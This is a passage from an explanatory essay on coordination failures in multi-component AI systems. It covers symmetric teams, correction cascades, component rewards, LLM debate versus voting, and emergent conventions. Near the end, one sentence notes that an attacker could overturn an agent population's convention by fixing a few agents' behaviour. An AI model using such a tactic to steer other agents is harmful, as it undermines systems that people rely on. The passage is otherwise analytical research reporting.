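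The same problem affects any components that choose among a finite number of options and randomise independently. The average payoff is then linear in each component's own probabilities, and it can be concave in all of them together only if no component's choice changes how much another's choice matters. Radner's condition therefore suits continuous quantities such as flows and voltages, but it rarely helps an engineer choosing between prompts, models or tools, because those choices nearly always interact.

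Later theorems relaxed other parts of the result. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) credits Krainak and colleagues with replacing a technical condition that had ruled out some applications. *Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) proves a similar result for systems that change continuously over time. Both theorems still depend on convexity.

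### Copies of one component

Many AI systems run several copies of one model, and designers often train a single policy for all of them. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) studied the case where the copies share a payoff. They proved that if no small change to the common policy improves the payoff, no change by a single copy, however large, improves it either.

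The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one member could gain by switching to some action, and every member instead shifts a tiny probability to that action. This is far more likely to change exactly one member's behaviour than several at once, so the average payoff rises. That contradicts the assumption that no small change to the common policy helps.

This helps stability but makes correction harder. Emmons and colleagues point out that once an engineer has trained a shared policy to a local optimum, retraining one agent can't improve the team, and at least two agents have to change.

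In their example, two identical taxis each choose whether to serve passengers going home or passengers going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis choose different groups and 1 if they choose the same one. If both taxis must follow the same policy, the best one is a coin toss, which earns 1.5 on average. If one taxi then switches to always serving passengers going to work, the average stays at 1.5 while the other keeps tossing its coin, but rises to 2 if the other always serves passengers going home.

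The taxis can move away from the coin toss in small steps, because once one of them becomes more likely to choose work, the other does better by driving home. Emmons and colleagues prove that, except in degenerate games, a small joint improvement of this kind exists exactly when the best common policy involves randomising. In randomly generated games with two to five players, the best common policy involved randomising in 36 to 60 percent of cases, depending on the size of the game.

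When the common policy doesn't randomise, the subagents can't escape it through a series of small improvements. Suppose ten robots earn 1 if all of them play *a*, slightly more if exactly one plays *b* and the other nine play *c*, and nothing otherwise. If all ten follow the same policy, their best chance of reaching the second arrangement is about 39 percent, when each plays *b* with probability 1/10 and *c* otherwise. Even if that arrangement paid 2.5, they would average only 0.97, so playing *a* would still be the best common policy. To get from there to the better arrangement, all ten robots have to change at once, and one of them has to change differently from the rest.

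### Fixes that make the system worse

So far, changes to each component have been judged by their effect on the whole team. In practice, engineers often improve a component's own accuracy, which can harm the system.

Sculley, Holt and colleagues describe how this happens in "correction cascades" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. A team has a model for one problem and needs a model for a slightly different one. It trains a second model that takes the first one's output and adds a small correction, rather than training one from scratch. Other teams may then build further corrections on top. Eventually, improving any single model makes the whole system less accurate, which they call an "improvement deadlock".

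Suppose a model predicts delivery times and always guesses too low, by 8 minutes for half the orders and by 12 for the other half. A second model has learned to add 10 minutes, so the final predictions are off by 2 minutes. Engineers then replace the first model with one that is never off by more than 1 minute. The second model still adds 10, and the average error rises to about 10 minutes.

Sculley and colleagues write from experience at Google and give no measurements of how often this happens. They recommend learning the correction inside the original model, or accepting the extra work of building a separate one. They also warn that improving one model can hurt a system that combines several models' predictions. Such systems work well when the models make different mistakes, so the combined predictions can get worse if the improved model's remaining mistakes coincide more often with the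 others'.

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) measured the effects of fixing components separately and together in an image-captioning system. A visual detector lists words for what it finds in the image. A language model, which has no access to the image, turns those words into 500 candidate captions, and a reranker picks one. The researchers paid people to correct each component's output by hand, fed the corrections back into the system, and asked people to rate the final captions for 1,000 images.

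| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8 percent |
| Visual detector | 68.0 percent |
| Language model | 59.3 percent |
| Reranker | 73.6 percent |
| All three | 86.9 percent |

Some corrections made captions worse. For one image of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. With the computer removed from the list, the language model assigned such a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses that it described a person instead. Correcting only the detector's list of activities left 57.1 percent of captions satisfactory, seven fewer captions than with no correction. That difference is too small to prove much by itself, but correcting objects and activities together also did slightly worse than correcting objects alone.

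On the whole, though, this system was not in deadlock. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 gained by correcting everything at once. A team that improved one component at a time would have made steady progress, as long as it checked the final captions. It would also have needed to choose the right component, since the designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

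### Rewards that track the whole system

Current systems combine language models with search tools, code and other models, and running the whole system after every small change is expensive. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) tries to give each component its own reward that tracks the whole system's performance.

1. They run the system up to one component and sample two possible outputs from it.
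2. They run the rest of the system with each output, repeatedly if necessary, to see which gives the better final result.
3. They train a reward model to give that output the higher score.
4. They adjust the component to raise this reward, and keep the change only if the whole system does better on a small set of test cases.
5. They update the reward models as the system changes.

Without such training, it is hard to tell which outputs help. Wu and colleagues gave 20 examples to the language model GPT-4o and asked it to judge components' outputs. It preferred the output with the better final result 49.5 percent of the time, no better than chance, compared with 78 percent for the trained reward models. GPT-4o is an old model, but the result gives reason to doubt the first premise. A component might be good at finding flaws in its own output but unable to identify which of them affect the final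 result.

The method improved all five systems it was tested on. A question-answering system rose from 33.8 to 50.5 on a 100-point scale, and a code-writing system from 36.7 to 38.9. Checking the whole system before accepting a change also avoids the worst surprises of a correction cascade. In the delivery example, though, that check would reject the better first model, because the final error rises while the second model still adds 10 minutes.

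Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their method converges to a configuration that no component can improve by changing alone, which is again the Nash condition. They acknowledge that meeting it doesn't guarantee the best configuration when the problem isn't concave. Their experiments don't show whether any of the five systems stopped short of a better joint configuration.

### Correction by discussion

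Components that exchange messages might find corrections that none of them would find alone. Cheap talk is less of a problem here than in the stag hunt, because agents that share a goal have no reason to mislead one another. In multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own, and usually vote at the end.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of discussion from the effect of voting. They ran five copies of a small language model on seven benchmarks and compared several forms of debate with a simple vote on the copies' first answers.

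| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 percent | 62.0 percent |
| Best form of debate | 73.8 percent | 69.9 percent |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 percent | 72.4 percent |

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model much like the urns in the signalling game. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, itself included.

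Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right with probability 60 percent. On average, three of the five answers are right and two are wrong. Adding these counts to each agent's weights raises them to 6 and 4 on average, so the expected probability of a right answer is still 60 percent. Some discussions spread the right answer and others spread the wrong one, and the two effects cancel out on average.

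After one round of discussion, the majority vote of these five agents is right about 66.7 percent of the time, down from about 68.3 percent. The vote gets worse because agents that have heard the same answers tend to make the same mistakes.

The model leaves out the main reason for holding a debate, which is that a good argument should persuade more agents than a bad one. If that happened, average accuracy would rise from round to round, but in the experiments it stayed almost flat.

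Debate did much better when the researchers made every agent keep a correct answer once it had given one. With Qwen and five rounds of debate, average accuracy rose to 82.9 percent, well above the simple vote. Nobody can do this in practice without already knowing the answers, but it shows that discussion helps if something reliably distinguishes corrections from new mistakes. A practical substitute, in which agents keep an answer that matches the majority, reached 76.3 percent after two rounds, better than ordinary debate but no better than voting.

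*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate with self-correction. Ten copies of a model answered each question, revised their answers twice, and then voted. Before each revision, each copy read either the other nine copies' answers (debate) or only its own (self-correction). The first three rows below are for difficult arithmetic problems and the last three for university-level science, logic and accounting.

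| Model | One agent, one attempt | Debate | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 percent | 58.8 percent | 61.0 percent |
| Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 percent | 20.7 percent | 48.3 percent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 percent | 39.3 percent | 41.0 percent |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 percent | 60.7 percent | 66.7 percent |
| Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 percent | 62.0 percent | 65.3 percent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 percent | 45.0 percent | 47.7 percent |

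The table gives the first premise some support. Part of the gain over a single attempt comes from voting, but the accuracy of the self-correcting teams also tended to rise from round to round. Self-correction outperformed debate in all six comparisons, although the differences for Llama may be due to chance. Debate also used more than twice as many tokens.

The worst case was Ministral on arithmetic, where agents with a correct answer abandoned it 70 percent of the time after reading the other agents' work. At least one of the ten agents had the right answer for 53 percent of the problems, but the team chose it for only 20.7 percent.

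A team can get stuck this way even though all its members want the right answer. Suppose a team has ten agents and all of them vote for the same wrong answer. If one changes its vote, the result stays the same, so no agent can improve the outcome alone. Six have to change before the right answer has a majority. The equilibrium isn't strict, because a dissenter loses nothing, but an agent that gives weight to what the others think has a reason to go along with them.

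Larger or more varied groups don't always avoid the problem. Wynn and Satija (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate could lower accuracy over time even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because models often gave up correct answers to agree. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) reports that debates among three agents without a central judge could be more accurate than one or two agents, though they too sometimes settled on a wrong answer. Choi and colleagues found a modest benefit from giving agents different roles on medical questions, where debate reached 84.2 percent accuracy and voting 82.4. With different roles on school mathematics, voting was more accurate than debate, at 93.7 percent to 89.0.

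These results are a good reason not to assume that discussion corrects errors. They are weaker evidence about the best systems of 2026, because Bertalanič and Fortuna tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Choi and colleagues tested none above 32 billion. A stronger model may be better at recognising a good argument.

### Conventions that a few agents can overturn

Agents can settle on a common behaviour and keep it without ever discussing what they are doing. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 language-model agents at random. In each meeting, both agents picked a name from a list, and each gained 100 points if the names matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a memory of its last five meetings and no information that it belonged to a group.

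With ten names to choose from, the whole group soon settled on one. Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly such a convention held by starting groups in full agreement on one of two names and adding committed agents, which always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 percent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which name the group had started with. One model's groups abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents.

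A subagent that always gave the best reply would behave more predictably. Matching on either name earns the same reward, so it would switch once it expected more than half its partners to use the new one. If a match on the new name earned 200 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 37.5 percent, so a small minority would still not be enough to make it switch. Some of the language models switched much more readily than this, and others less readily.

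Neither name was better than the other, so these groups were not stuck in a Pareto-dominated equilibrium. But the experiment shows that a convention can persist without anyone enforcing it, and that a designer could sometimes replace a bad convention, or an attacker a good one, by holding the behaviour of a few agents fixed.

Components that check themselves face another difficulty. When one of the models chose between the names Q and M with no memory of earlier meetings, it picked M 50.8 percent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third meeting the share was 56.3 percent, and groups tended to settle on M. The bias came from how the agents reacted to particular sequences of successes and failures, so testing an agent's first choice would not have revealed it.

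### A check for two components

To find out whether a system is locked in, an engineer has to test changing the components together as well as separately. For the two delivery models, there are four combinations.

| First model | Second model | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Adds 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| New | Adds 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Old | Adds nothing | 10 minutes |
| New | Adds nothing | 1 minute |

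Either change alone raises the error from 2 minutes to 10, but both together lower it to 1. If the engineers change one component at a time and keep a change only when it immediately improves the final prediction, the error stays at 2 minutes. The system could have started to improve without a joint change if one of the single changes had lowered the error. If the joint change had also raised the error, the engineers would have had no reason from these results to change the system, although some other replacement might still be better.

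Changing one component can have a different effect once the other adapts. If the engineers install the new first model and retrain the second on its output, the second learns to add nothing, and the error falls to 1 minute. It is therefore worth testing each change twice, once with the other component fixed and once with it retrained. Testing on stored data means customers don't receive the predictions that are off by 10 minutes.

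When components have different payoffs, each needs a separate record, because a component may reject a change that raises the total payoff but lowers its own share.

The check gets expensive as components multiply, even with only one alternative for each.

| Components | Single changes | Pairs of changes | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
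| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |

Nushi and colleagues spent $250 on having people rate the captions in their full set of corrections. At that price per combination, rating every combination for ten components would cost about $256,000, not counting the cost of building the alternatives. Automatic scoring is cheaper, but the number of combinations still doubles with each added component, and the same growth slows learning rules that explore joint actions.

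Testing only pairs of components keeps the number of tests manageable. In a chain of ten components, an engineer could reduce it further by testing only the nine pairs in which one component passes data directly to the other. An engineer using either method would miss the better arrangement for the ten robots, because all ten have to change together.

Another option is to train the whole system several times from different starting points and keep the best result. In the random and coordination games that Emmons and colleagues tested, a single run found the best known common policy only 24 percent of the time in the hardest cases, but the best of ten runs found it at least 87 percent of the time. Those games had at most five players with five actions each. "Best known" meant the best of 20 runs, so even the successful runs may have missed a better policy.
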